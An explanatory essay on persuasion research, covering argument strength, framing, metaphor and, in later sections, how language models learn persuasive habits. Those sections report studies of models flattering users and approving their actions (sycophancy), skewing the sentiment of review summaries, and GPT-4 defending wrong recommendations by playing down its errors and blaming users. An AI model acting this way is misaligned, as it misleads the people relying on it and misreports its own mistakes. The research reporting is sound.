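The same words can persuade by either route. An imaginary cigarette advertisement shows a couple riding through mountains, with a list of twenty reasons why the brand is best printed below. Older smokers who worry about their health may read the reasons and weigh them, while teenagers who don't smoke may notice only that there are twenty. For teenage smokers, who care how a brand makes them look, the mountains are relevant information. In this theory, an "argument" is any information that bears on what a person thinks matters about the subject, which includes much that Aristotle would not have classed as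 argument.

Petty and Cacioppo expect opinions formed by the central route to last longer, resist counterarguments better, and predict behaviour better. Someone who has gone over the reasons several times can remember them and use them to answer objections. Opinions that rest on a cue need constant reminders, which political posters can provide.

Readers who rely on cues may be acting reasonably. O'Keefe points out that knowledge is so specialised that trusting an expert is often rational. Gorgias's voters could do this too, if they could tell which candidate was the expert.

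### Nine arguments or three?

Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, tested the two routes to persuasion on American students. Each student heard strong or weak arguments for a new exam, from a source with high or low expertise. Argument quality influenced the students more than the source's expertise did when the exam would affect them personally, and less when it wouldn't.

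In 1984 Petty and Cacioppo asked whether the sheer number of arguments could act as a cue. They again used a proposal that students should have to pass a comprehensive exam in their final year, and varied three things:

- whether the exam would arrive soon enough to affect the students reading about it
- whether the message had three arguments or nine
- whether the arguments were all strong or all weak

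*Top 10 reasons* quotes a strong and a weak argument for requiring undergraduates to take exams. The strong one was that the national accrediting board would give the university its highest rating if it introduced the exams. The weak one was that requiring them of graduate students but not undergraduates was "analogous to racial discrimination".

Students whom the exam wouldn't affect agreed more with nine arguments than with three, even when the arguments were weak. Students it would affect were persuaded more by nine strong arguments than by three, but less by nine weak arguments than by three, because the extra weak arguments gave careful readers more to object to. Wood, Kallgren and Priesler (1985), in *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion*, suggest that people who have found that strong messages tend to be longer and more detailed may learn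 a rule that length implies strength.

Other experiments had more mixed results. *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing* (Chaiken, 1980) gave people either two arguments or six. The number affected only those who expected to discuss the topic later, while the others responded to whether they liked the communicator. *Relationship between Involvement in an Issue and Number of Arguments* compared three arguments with nine, and made some students care by letting them vote on their own final exam questions. The number had no significant overall effect, but the arguments were of middling quality, so careful readers had no strong reason to change their opinion either way.

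A long list of arguments can also change how readers see its author. *Fifteen Reasons You Should Read This Paper* (2025) found that giving many arguments makes a source seem more expert, but also more intent on persuading. An article from the Rotman School of Management describes readers wondering whether someone with so many reasons has a hidden agenda. In Aristotle's terms, the writer seems to have more practical wisdom but may also seem to have less goodwill.

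### Can the model be wrong?

The main objection to the elaboration likelihood model is that it can fit almost any outcome. Under the model, any feature of a message can act as an argument or a cue, or change how much people think and in what direction, so a researcher who has seen the results can always find a role that fits them. If nine arguments persuade careless readers, the researcher can say that the number of arguments was a cue. If they persuade only involved readers, as in Chaiken's experiment, the researcher can say that those readers were weighing the content.

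The definition of a strong argument raises a similar problem. Petty and Cacioppo call a message strong if people told to think about it have mostly favourable thoughts. *A Normative And Empirical Approach* (2002) takes up O'Keefe's complaint that if a supposedly strong message failed to persuade careful readers, researchers would conclude that it hadn't been strong, and the result wouldn't count against the theory.

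Defenders reply that the model ties each role to a level of thinking. As people think more, the quality of the arguments should matter more and cues should matter less. Researchers who test their arguments on one group, and then decide which members of another group will have a reason to care, are making a prediction that could fail. In the 1984 experiment, a longer list of weak arguments could have won over the students facing the exam, but it didn't. This is a good answer for experiments that set the level of thinking in advance, though a much weaker one for explanations supplied afterwards.

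In *Cognitive Processing of Persuasive Message Cues*, Stiff preferred a different theory, based on Daniel Kahneman's work on attention. In this theory, people can find more mental capacity when a task demands it, so an involved reader could take in both the arguments and the source. But Petty and Cacioppo describe their two routes as the ends of a continuum, and O'Keefe stresses that, under their model, an expert source makes less difference to a careful reader but can still make some.

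Testing arguments in advance shows which ones work, but not why. *The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model* found that the earlier experiments had not separated how well an argument supports its conclusion from how desirable the promised result is. Most students would like their university to have the accrediting board's highest rating, so those who thought carefully about the exam may have been responding to that prospect rather than to better reasoning. The experiments therefore can't show that careful readers recognise a good argument in Aristotle's or Toulmin's sense.

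## How far can wording alone change a judgement?

The strong and weak arguments for student exams made different claims, so those experiments can't show what wording alone does. Psychologists who study framing try to keep the facts the same and change only the description. A framing effect is a change in judgement caused by how someone describes a matter or which aspect of it they stress.

If supporters of a crossing on Hill Street cite four accidents in five years, an opponent could reply, just as truthfully, that 1,822 of the last 1,826 days passed without one. This is an equivalence frame, since a reader can work out either statement from the other. If the opponent writes about delays to buses instead, that is an emphasis frame, which brings in another consideration. Readers who change their minds because of the delays have a new reason for doing so, while those swayed by the count of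 days without an accident seem to have learned nothing new.

### The disease problem

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes for fighting it. One group read the programmes' outcomes described as lives saved, and the other read them described as deaths.

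| Wording | Certain option | Gamble | Chose the certain option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved (152 students) | 200 people live | 1/3 chance that all 600 live, 2/3 chance that none do | 72% |
| Deaths (155 students) | 400 people die | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that all 600 do | 22% |

If 200 of the 600 live, the other 400 die, so both groups faced the same choice. University teachers and physicians reversed their preferences in the same way.

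Tversky and Kahneman explained the reversal with prospect theory, their account of how people choose between risky options. In this theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. The word "saved" suggests a reference point at which everyone dies, so every survivor is a gain, while "die" suggests one at which everyone lives, so every death is a loss. Each additional life saved or lost counts for a little less than the one before. Saving 600 people therefore feels less than three times as good as saving 200, so a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 seems worse than saving 200 for certain. For the same reason, 600 deaths feel less than one and a half times as bad as 400, so a two-in-three chance of 600 deaths seems better than 400 certain deaths.

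Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, put numbers on this by studying how 25 graduate students chose between gambles for money. For the typical student, a gain of *x* was worth *x*^0.88, and a loss of *x* was worth −2.25 × *x*^0.88. These figures can be applied to the disease problem, leaving the probabilities as they are:

| Option | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Save 200 for certain | 200^0.88 | 105.9 |
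| 1/3 chance of saving 600 | 1/3 × 600^0.88 | 92.8 |
| Lose 400 for certain | −2.25 × 400^0.88 | −438.5 |
| 2/3 chance of losing 600 | 2/3 × −2.25 × 600^0.88 | −417.7 |

The certain option scores higher when the outcomes are gains, and the gamble scores higher when they are losses. The exponent causes this reversal, since the two options would tie in both versions if it were 1. People often explain the disease problem by saying that losses hurt more than gains please, but the 2.25 multiplies the losses in both options and so can't change which is worse.

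The calculation predicts the direction of the effect but not its size, so it can't predict that 72% of people would take the certain option under one wording and 22% under the other. It also leaves out another part of the theory, that people give moderate and high probabilities less weight than they should. This makes a two-in-three chance of 600 deaths seem less bad than it is, and the gamble even more attractive.

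Later experiments found the same pattern, though usually a weaker one. In the Many Labs project, Klein and colleagues (2014) repeated the disease problem with more than 6,000 people at 36 sites. The effect was 0.60 standard deviations, about half the original 1.13. Kühberger's 1998 meta-analysis combined results from 136 papers on framing and risky choices and found an average effect of 0.31. Many of those papers used designs quite different from the disease problem, which is probably one reason the average is lower.

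### Lean beef and half a vaccine

Framing also affects judgements that involve no gamble. Levin and Gaeth (1988) found that people thought better of ground beef labelled "75% lean" than of the same beef labelled "25% fat". The label made less difference to people who had tasted the meat. People also rate a medical treatment more highly when they read how many patients survive than when they read how many die (Sher and McKenzie, *Framing Effects and Rationality*).

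Tversky and Kahneman describe a similar result for an imaginary vaccine that cuts the risk of catching a disease from 20% to 10%. People found it less attractive when it was described as working in half of all cases than when it was described as giving full protection against one of two equally common strains. The second description offers certainty about one strain, even though the overall risk is the same.

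There is only weak evidence that campaigners can persuade more people by picking the right one of two frames, for example by warning smokers what they will lose instead of telling them what they could gain by quitting. O'Keefe and Jensen (2006) combined studies with more than 50,000 participants and found almost no overall difference in persuasiveness between messages about gains and messages about losses. The frames do change how people feel. *Can Emotions Capture the Elusive Gain-Loss Framing Effect?*, a meta-analysis with 5,772 participants, found that gain messages produced more positive emotions, by 0.31 standard deviations, and loss messages produced more negative ones, by 0.22. Positive emotions then made the gain messages more effective. If negative emotions help loss messages in the same way, the two kinds of message could easily be equally persuasive overall.

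### Is it irrational to be swayed?

Tversky and Kahneman compared frames to viewpoints on a landscape. Just as the higher of two mountains should still look higher from a different viewpoint, a rational person's preference between options shouldn't reverse when someone rewords them. This argument assumes that both wordings tell the reader the same thing.

McKenzie and Nelson (2003) challenged that assumption. A glass filled to the middle is both half full and half empty, but people are more likely to call it half empty if it was full to begin with. A listener who hears "half empty" can therefore reasonably guess that the glass used to be fuller. Sher and McKenzie (2006) call two frames "information equivalent" only if the listener can infer nothing relevant from the speaker's choice between them, and argue that framing effects are evidence of irrationality only when the frames meet this stricter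 test. The beef labels may well fail it because, as Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain, "75% lean" may suggest that the beef is leaner than usual, and "25% fat" that it is fattier than usual. On this account, shoppers who prefer the first label are making a sensible inference about how the beef compares with other beef.

This explanation works better for the beef than for the disease, because readers of both versions of the disease problem are told that 600 people are expected to die, which leaves them less to guess. The inference may be sensible, but in an experiment it is also false, because the researchers assigned the wording at random. *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* argues that breaking a rule of logic in a contrived experiment doesn't show that people decide badly in their natural environment. That is a fair defence of the shoppers' habit, but an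 advertiser could exploit the habit. For example, a butcher whose beef is fattier than average can print "75% lean" on the packet and let customers assume that it is leaner than average.

David Mandel made a different objection, which applies to the disease problem itself. People may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200 people will be saved", and "400 people will die" as "at least 400 people will die". Choosing differently in the two versions would then make sense, because the certain option might save more than 200 people in the first and fewer than 200 in the second. With the original wording, 58% of Mandel's participants chose the certain option when it was described in terms of lives saved, and 26% when it was described in terms of deaths. When he added "exactly", the figures were 59% and 43%, so the gap halved from 32 points to 16.

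Mandel had only about 38 people in each group, and a difference of that size between the two gaps could easily have arisen by chance. Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson repeated the experiment in *Exactly* (2013) with about 98 people per group and found a strong framing effect even with "exactly" in the text. Their colleague Uri Simonsohn had been using the word in a classroom version for years. In his two most recent classes, with 250 students in total, 63% chose to save 200 people for certain, but only 25% chose to let 400 die.

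Mandel later asked people how they had understood the numbers. He found the usual framing effect among those who read them as "at least" and no effect among those who read them as exact. This is better evidence for his view than the first experiment. But he didn't assign the interpretations at random, so the people who read the numbers as exact may also be the ones who notice that 600 minus 200 is 400.

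In 1995 Kühberger removed the framing effect by telling readers what would happen to everyone, including the people the original wording leaves out. Mandel can argue that the fuller wording cleared up an ambiguity, but prospect theory would also predict a smaller effect, because a sentence saying that 200 people will be saved and 400 will not contains both frames.

Neither objection explains another of the problems in the 1981 paper, which gave 150 people two decisions to consider together. In the first, 84% preferred a certain gain of $240 to a 25% chance of gaining $1,000. In the second, 87% preferred a 75% chance of losing $1,000 to a certain loss of $750. Most people (73%) made both of these choices, which together amount to:

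- a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760.

The two options they turned down amount to:

- a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750.

The second pair is $10 better whether they win or lose. When Tversky and Kahneman showed the combined gambles to another 86 people, all of them chose the better pair. It's hard to see what a reasonable person could have inferred from how the original problem was presented that would justify giving up $10. Some framing effects are therefore mistakes, even if the preference for lean beef isn't.

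### Crime as a beast

A metaphor can frame a subject with a single word. In *Metaphors We Think With* (2011), Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky first asked people what they would do about a real virus infecting a city or a wild beast preying on one. People wanted to find the source of the virus and stop it spreading, but to capture the beast and kill or cage it. Thibodeau and Boroditsky then tested whether these ideas would carry over to crime. Participants read a short report on rising crime in an imaginary American city. The report called crime either a beast or a virus. When this was the only word that differed, 71% of those who read "beast" proposed tougher enforcement, compared with 54% of those who read "virus".

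In *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (2013), Thibodeau and Boroditsky had people read a metaphor and then choose from a list of solutions instead of writing their own. The metaphor influenced even those who couldn't remember which one they had read. Most participants didn't think it had affected them.

Gerard Steen and colleagues pointed out that these experiments had no version without a metaphor and no record of what people thought before they read the report. The original text also contained other figurative language that might have supported the frame, such as a city whose "defense systems have weakened". *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* (2014) reports four experiments designed to fix these problems, which found no effect of the metaphor. Reading about crime made people more favourable to enforcement whichever version they read, including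 the one with no metaphor.

Thibodeau and Boroditsky responded with *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (2015). They argued that public opinion about crime had changed since their first experiments, and again found that the metaphors made a difference. The change in opinion could explain why the same materials worked in one year and not in another, but it also means that the effect is fragile. Sopory and Dillard (2002) combined earlier experiments on many topics and found that metaphorical messages were more persuasive than literal ones, but the correlation was only 0.07, equivalent to a difference of about 0.14 standard deviations. A gap of 17 points from one word is much more than we should expect from a typical metaphor.

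### Choosing what to stress

Political arguments depend more on what they emphasise than on rewording the same information. Nelson, Clawson and Oxley (1997) showed people news reports about a planned rally by the Ku Klux Klan, an American white supremacist group. People were more willing to tolerate the rally when the report presented it as a matter of free speech than as a threat to public order. This response need not be irrational, because most people care about both free speech and public order, and each report reminds them of one.

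In real politics, someone usually supplies the other frame. Chong and Druckman (2007), in *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies*, gave people various combinations of arguments about a proposal to limit a city's growth. They had tested beforehand which arguments people found strong. One strong argument for the proposal was that it would protect open land, and a strong one against it was that it would make housing more expensive. Each changed opinions when people read it alone, but the effects roughly cancelled out when they read both. A weak argument had little influence against a strong one even if people read it twice, and it sometimes backfired.

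This makes it seem less likely that framing works on everyone. But the result depends on both sides having a strong argument and an equal chance to make it. As in the exam experiments, "strong" means only that people found the argument strong.

A meta-analysis by Amsalem and Zoizner (2022) covers political framing more broadly. *Effect sizes in political science* lists its 408 effects as correlations. The median was 0.13, and the middle half were between 0.06 and 0.24. If the groups were equal in size, the median is about 0.26 standard deviations, or six or seven points on the 0–100 scale of the earlier invented example. This is a noticeable effect for a change of emphasis in a short text, though far smaller than the effect in the original disease problem.

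The effect of wording may be smaller still on subjects people are already arguing about. *Framing Effects* describes a survey experiment that Bechtel and colleagues (2015) ran during a heated Swiss referendum on immigration. Voters who saw a frame moved closer to the position of the party they already supported, whichever side the frame favoured.

Researchers disagree about how long the effects last. Lecheler and de Vreese (2011) still detected the effect of a news frame after two weeks, especially among people with moderate political knowledge. Chong and Druckman (2010) found that the effect of a message tended to fade. When people read opposing messages some time apart, most gave more weight to the recent one, so the two no longer cancelled out. The exceptions were people who form an opinion as they read and then remember the opinion instead of the arguments. A campaigner who can repeat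 a frame just before a vote therefore has an advantage that would not show up in a single-session experiment.

### When a model writes the summary

A language model that summarises a text has to stress some things and leave others out, so it frames the text even if nobody has asked it to persuade anyone. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this changes the tone. The researchers had several models summarise product reviews and news interviews, and used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to label each original and each summary as positive, neutral or negative. The summary's label differed from the original's in 26.42% of cases.

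Some of these differences probably come from labelling errors. When Alessa and colleagues checked GPT-4o-mini on 500 Amazon reviews, its labels matched the reviewers' star ratings 92% of the time. If it had an independent 8% chance of mislabelling each text, it would give a review and a perfectly faithful summary different labels about 15% of the time. Three of the four models in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, the first version of the research, changed the label of 14.5% to 16% of product reviews. Because a labeller that misreads a review is likely to misread its summary in the same way, the real rate of false differences should be lower than 15%, but it's unlikely to be zero.

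The first version also gives an example of how hard the labels are to interpret. A customer praises a tablet's price, apps and appearance, then complains about its storage, speakers and battery and says he is returning it. GPT-4o-mini labelled the review neutral and the summary negative. The summary leaves out most of the praise, but someone deciding whether to buy the tablet might find that emphasis right, since the customer was returning it.

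The most common change in the product reviews was from positive to neutral, while the interviews mostly moved between neutral and negative, in both directions, so the models weren't consistently flattering either. All four models are now old, and most were small. Two newer models that Alessa and colleagues added later, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-27B, changed the labels more often, in 27% to 28% of reviews and 42% to 46% of interviews.

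Alessa and colleagues asked 70 people whether they would buy products such as headsets and radios. Some participants read original reviews that were neutral or negative, and others read summaries that had turned them positive. People chose the product 84% of the time after reading the summaries, compared with 52% after reading the originals. That is an increase of 32 percentage points, or about 62%, although UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* says customers were "32% more likely" to buy. Those who read the summaries were also willing to pay 4.5% more.

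Neither percentage measures the effect on an ordinary shopper, because the researchers deliberately picked extreme cases. In the first version, only about 4% of review summaries turned a neutral or negative review positive, and the more common changes would presumably make people less keen to buy. The experiment also tests more than wording, because a summary that makes a negative review positive has misreported it, whereas "75% lean" is true of the beef. One peer reviewer objected that the study has no comparison with human summarisers, who also change the tone of what they summarise. Alessa and colleagues replied that companies use models on a scale at which human summarisers aren't an option.

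In *Soft Deception by Design*, Quan found a more consistent bias in AI summaries of hotel reviews. On a sentiment scale, the summaries were on average 0.23 more positive than the reviews, and up to 0.45 more positive for low-quality hotels. The bias was also larger for hotels with few reviews. Negative reviews leave more room for a summary to be more positive, so a model that wrote everything in the same mild tone would produce part of this pattern, though the reason makes little difference to a traveller trying to avoid a bad hotel.

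*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found a similar loss of opinion in essays on whether money leads to happiness. The share of essays that took no side was 68.9% higher among people who relied heavily on a model than among people who had no access to one. People without a firm view may have used the model more, which would explain some of the difference.

Other experiments measure how slanted summaries affect readers. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 people mock search results on one of four disputed health topics. The pages had an AI summary stressing benefits, one stressing harms, or, in the control group, no summary. The summaries stressing benefits moved attitudes by 0.25 standard deviations, and those stressing harms moved them by 0.27 in the other direction. Both effects are close to the typical effect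 in the political meta-analysis. These are emphasis frames, so readers may have been responding to information that was new to them.

The effects on people's intentions and on the policies they supported were weaker. Only the summaries about harms clearly affected these, by 0.21 and 0.23 standard deviations. Xu and colleagues found no reliable difference in strength when they compared the two kinds of summary directly, so this doesn't show that warnings work better than promises. Moving the summary from the middle of the page to the top made its effect somewhat stronger, but only on attitudes.

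Readers may not notice these effects. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 278 people using Amazon's AI summaries of customer reviews. Both the summaries and the reviews changed what people thought of a product, and negative summaries had more effect than positive ones. People said they preferred the reviews, but they often underestimated how much the summaries had influenced them, just as most readers of the crime report underestimated the metaphor's influence.

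A model can also rewrite a single claim in several styles. *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) reports 2,400 human judgements of true and false claims, some in their original wording and others reworded to sound, for example, emotional, authoritative or sensational. The style affected how often people accepted the false claims, but had no reliable effect on the true ones. People who knew the topic well accepted false claims more often than chance in the original wording, but not in the authoritative or sensational versions, so making a falsehood sound more impressive doesn't necessarily make it more believable.

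Models are also sensitive to framing, so a user's wording can affect the advice they give. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) tested models from several families on two logically equivalent versions of a choice. The models picked the second option 4.3% of the time in one version and 68.8% in the other, a larger shift than Tversky and Kahneman found in their students. The size of the effect varies a great deal between models, and some recent models that reason at length before answering hardly respond to whether a choice is worded as a gain or a loss.

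In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026), each model could read up to four cards of background information before choosing between a safe option and a gamble. Reading cards reduced the gap in choices between the gain and loss wordings in most models, but rarely removed it. The gap was reliably under 10 points in only two of the 18 combinations of model and card limit, and two models kept gaps of 28 to 66 points. Students who did the same task showed a 19-point gap when they opened no more than one card and no clear gap when they opened more. But the students chose how many cards to open, and those who opened more may be people who would have noticed the wording anyway.

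## How do language models come to write persuasively?

Developers can train a model specifically to persuade, but chatbots also pick up persuasive habits from their ordinary training. The AI summaries of hotel reviews, for example, were more positive than the reviews, although nobody had asked for promotional text.

### Learning from other people's persuasion

The text that a model learns to predict includes speeches, sermons, advertisements, charity appeals and arguments on internet forums. To predict these well, it has to learn their usual patterns. If a charity's letter opens by describing one hungry child, a request for money will probably follow. If a speaker has begun two clauses with "we shall fight", a third is likely. The model can then use the same patterns to write persuasive text of its own.

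Pretraining doesn't reward persuasion. A speech that lost the vote is as useful for learning to predict text as one that won. The model learns what persuaders tend to write, which resembles the knack Plato had in mind when he called rhetoric flattery, except that Plato's speakers had watched how their audiences reacted. The model gets that kind of feedback in post-training.

### From a preference to a habit

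In one common kind of post-training, people compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. The developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict these choices. Then the developer adjusts the language model so that its answers get higher scores from the reward model, with a penalty for drifting too far from how it wrote before.

Suppose the resident of Hill Street asks a model to comment on her letter about the crossing, and it can reply in two ways:

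- "This is a heartfelt and convincing letter. I would only fix the comma in the second line."
- "The letter never mentions the four accidents, so the council can easily put it aside."

The second reply is more useful, but suppose that 60 out of 100 raters prefer the first. A standard formula for paired comparisons turns their votes into a difference in score:

*difference = ln(60 ÷ 40) = 0.41*

Suppose also that the model starts by giving each reply half the time. Training that reaches its optimum multiplies the odds of the pleasing reply by *e*^(difference ÷ β), where β is the strength of the penalty for drifting.

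| β | Odds multiplied by | Share of pleasing replies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 7.6 | 88% |
| 0.1 | 58 | 98% |

The model's replies match the raters' split under the strongest of these penalties, but under the weakest, the model almost always gives the same reply, even though 40% of raters voted against it.

Real raters also reward accuracy when they can recognise it, and a rater who knew about the four accidents might well prefer the second reply. A rater who can't check an answer has to rely on other things, such as how confident and fluent it sounds. In mathematics and programming, developers can avoid this problem by rewarding answers that pass an automatic check, but no such check exists for a letter to the council or advice after a quarrel.

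### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) studies a form of it in which the model approves of the user's actions without making a factual claim. A model can do this even while contradicting the user, for example by telling someone who writes "I think I did something wrong" that they did what was right for them.

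Cheng and colleagues gave 11 models 3,027 requests for advice and compared the replies with those of newspaper columnists and popular Reddit commenters. The models affirmed users' actions 50 percentage points more often than the humans, whose rate was 39%. The abstract says the models "affirm users' actions 50% more than humans do", which could be misread as a rise from 39% to about 58%. *Science* published a later version in March 2026. *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* (Lee, 2026), a Korean article about that version, gives an average gap of 49 points and a rate of 94% for the most approving model.

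These rates count only replies that clearly approved or clearly disapproved. The typical model gave such a reply to 885 of the 3,027 requests, so its approval rate of nearly nine in ten covers less than a third of its replies.

Another test used 2,000 Reddit posts in which people asked if they were in the wrong and the community decided they were. The models sided with the poster in 51% of these cases. Some commenters presumably did too, since the community's verdict is only the prevailing view, but it's unlikely that half of them did.

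Cheng and colleagues ran two experiments to find out how this approval affects people. In the first, 804 people read about a quarrel and then a reply that either approved of one person's behaviour or didn't, and answered as if they were that person. In the second, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own over eight rounds with a model that the researchers had set up to be either sycophantic or not. Participants gave ratings from 1 to 7.

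| Effect of sycophantic replies | Imagined quarrel | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −0.49 |

The effects were smaller, but still present, when people discussed their own lives. The sycophantic replies mentioned the other person in the quarrel less often, which may partly explain the effects. Each figure compares approving replies with critical ones, so some of the difference may come from criticism making people more willing to apologise. Lee reports that in the published version, 50% of people apologised or admitted fault with the sycophantic model on one exploratory measure, compared with 75% with the other model.

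People in both experiments rated the sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality. They also trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again. If ratings like these are used in training, they will push a model in the same direction as the votes on the Hill Street letter.

*맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026) describes a 2026 experiment by Braden Hall and William Hart in which 438 people each discussed a relationship problem with a chatbot that validated their thinking, one that challenged it, or a popular model with no special instructions. People liked the validating chatbot more and were keener to return to it. Those who talked to the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more and wrote longer replies, though people also write at length when defending themselves. The model with no special instructions had much the same effects as the validating chatbot.

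None of these experiments traces sycophancy back to training. For that link, Lee cites 2023 research from Anthropic and a May 2025 analysis by OpenAI of what went wrong with GPT-4o. Both support the view that rewarding answers people like makes a model more sycophantic. Instructions can partly offset this. In a Georgia Tech simulation, telling models not to simply agree reduced replies that went along with a user's delusions by 73.8%.

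### How model prose differs from human prose

Post-training also seems to change how models build sentences. In *Do LLMs Write like Humans?*, Reinhart, Brown and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 500 words of human texts and had them write the next 500. According to the summary in *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025), post-trained models used present participial clauses, as in "the council approved the crossing, *easing parents' fears*", two to five times as often as people did, and nominalisations, such as "the approval of the crossing", 1.5 to 2 times as often. GPT-4o and its smaller version used words like "camaraderie" and "palpable" more than 100 times as often as people did. Reinhart and colleagues found smaller differences from human writing in models that had only learned to predict text, which is good evidence that much of the style comes from post-training.

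Models also repeat themselves differently from human writers. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) found that they use a smaller vocabulary and reuse the same phrases. "One of the most" appeared 2,787 times in the models' texts and 870 times in a large collection of human ones. Churchill repeated "we shall fight" within one speech, so his listeners could hear it build. A reader who sees only one text by a model won't notice that its phrases appear in thousands of others.

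The bus driver's appeal for a crossing depended on his writing in the first person. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* reports that essays people wrote with a model contained 50% fewer pronouns, 14% more nouns and 33% more adjectives than essays they wrote alone. Even when the model was supposed to make only minimal edits, pronouns fell by 31% to 56%. The edits moved essays away from personal experience and towards impersonal argument, so a model asked to polish the driver's letter could remove the personal experience that made people trust him.

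Models can also remove evidence when they revise a text. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) found that models asked to improve scientific prose often removed references and used more negations and adverbial clauses. But in this formal writing, the measured features together explained only about 5.6% of the variation between human and model texts.

These comparisons cover prose in general, but Modzelewski, Golik and colleagues (2026) studied persuasive writing in *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?* They took human passages from news articles, diplomats' posts and Reddit debates, and had four models paraphrase them, make the persuasion stronger, make it subtler, or write something persuasive from a one-sentence summary. Then they asked models to tell persuasive texts from neutral ones. Detection scores were about 10% higher for texts written from a summary than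 for the human originals, and 5% higher for the strengthened versions. They suspect that models overdo the obvious signs of persuasion when they write freely.

The scores were about 20% lower for the subtler versions. A detector would also miss a text if the rewriting had removed the persuasion. That probably didn't happen often, because trained annotators who checked 400 of the models' texts found nearly 98% of them persuasive in the way the instructions required.

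### Sixty-two essays from two prompts

*How Persuasive Could LLMs Be?* (Raffini, Macori and colleagues, 2025) combined a close reading of persuasive essays with a test on readers. In April 2025, 62 students in Rome pasted one of two prompts into ChatGPT. One prompt asked for an essay on whether to encourage the use of robots to care for the elderly, and the other for one on the four-day working week and productivity.

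Most of the robot essays had the same six-paragraph plan. The first paragraph stated the thesis, the next two supported it, two more answered objections, and the last repeated the thesis. Cicero's *On Invention* also divides a speech into six parts, with the proof before the refutation. Schools have taught versions of this plan ever since, so the model was probably reproducing a plan from its training text. About four in five of the essays opened with a clause such as "As populations age worldwide".

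The metaphors were mostly dead ones, such as "fill the gap". Raffini and colleagues thought the essays made better use of antithesis, as in a claim that robots are "not just a technological choice" but "a social necessity". Groups of three were also common. In a later paper, *An Ethical and Rhetorical Framework to Analyze LLM-generated Texts*, Raffini, Macori and colleagues again found too much emphasis and signposting in argumentative essays by models.

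The essays were weakest where they had to answer a serious objection. One conceded that machines can't replace human warmth. The plan called for a refutation next, but the essay offered none and said only that the concession showed the need for "a balanced, complementary approach".

About half the readers on each topic said they now saw more benefits. Of the 30 who read about robots, 14 said their concerns hadn't changed and 7 said their concerns had grown. Their average agreement that robots could help old people at home fell from 3.8 to 3.6 on a five-point scale, even though the essays argued for it. With so few readers and no control group, that change may mean nothing. Raffini and colleagues suggest that heavy rhetoric and brief treatment of ethical worries made the robot essays less convincing. This is plausible, but robots also raise more worries than a day off does, and two topics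 aren't enough to separate the explanations.

### Consultants who pushed back

An essay can't respond to a reader who doubts it, but a chatbot can. Kate Kellogg of MIT and her colleagues studied what happens then in *GenAI as a Power Persuader*. As Walsh, in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, describes it, 72 people at the Boston Consulting Group used GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers logged all 4,339 prompts and sorted the tactics in the replies. (Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, gives the number of consultants as 244, possibly counting people who never challenged an answer.)

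When consultants questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 first produced more statistics in support of it. When they persisted, it apologised, praised them and assured them of its effort, but kept the recommendation. Further questions brought a wider mixture of appeals, which the researchers sorted under Aristotle's three headings:

- **Character:** GPT-4 displayed its calculations, played down its errors, or shifted the blame, as in "it seems you did not provide any financial data".
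- **Emotion:** It echoed the consultants' wording, told them they were right, and wrote as "we".
- **Argument:** It added comparisons and precise-looking figures that favoured its first answer.

These replies flattered the consultants but didn't give in to them, which is different from the sycophancy that Cheng and colleagues measured. Kellogg's colleague Hila Lifshitz blames a design intended to keep users. The logs can't confirm this, because they show what GPT-4 wrote but not why. A simpler explanation is that a model's earlier recommendation is part of the text it is continuing, and in most human writing, people who have just recommended something go on to defend it.

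The education writer Stephen Downes (2026) similarly says that models imitate how people respond when someone tells them to validate an answer. He also objects that GPT-4 dates from 2023, that the classification of appeals is even older, and that the task may not have had a correct answer. He says a business student might also defend a recommendation against a professor, and wouldn't necessarily be wrong.

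The most damaging objection is that nobody can prove which brand is the best investment, though Walsh writes that GPT-4 pushed its suggestions even when they were wrong. If the recommendation was reasonable, so was defending it with figures. Passing off an error as minor is harder to excuse. The result is also limited to an old model that few people still use. The Greek categories are old too, but their breadth is a bigger problem. Almost any reply to a challenge will contain a reason, an apology or a friendly phrase, so it's no surprise that the researchers found all three appeals.

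### Can a model have character?

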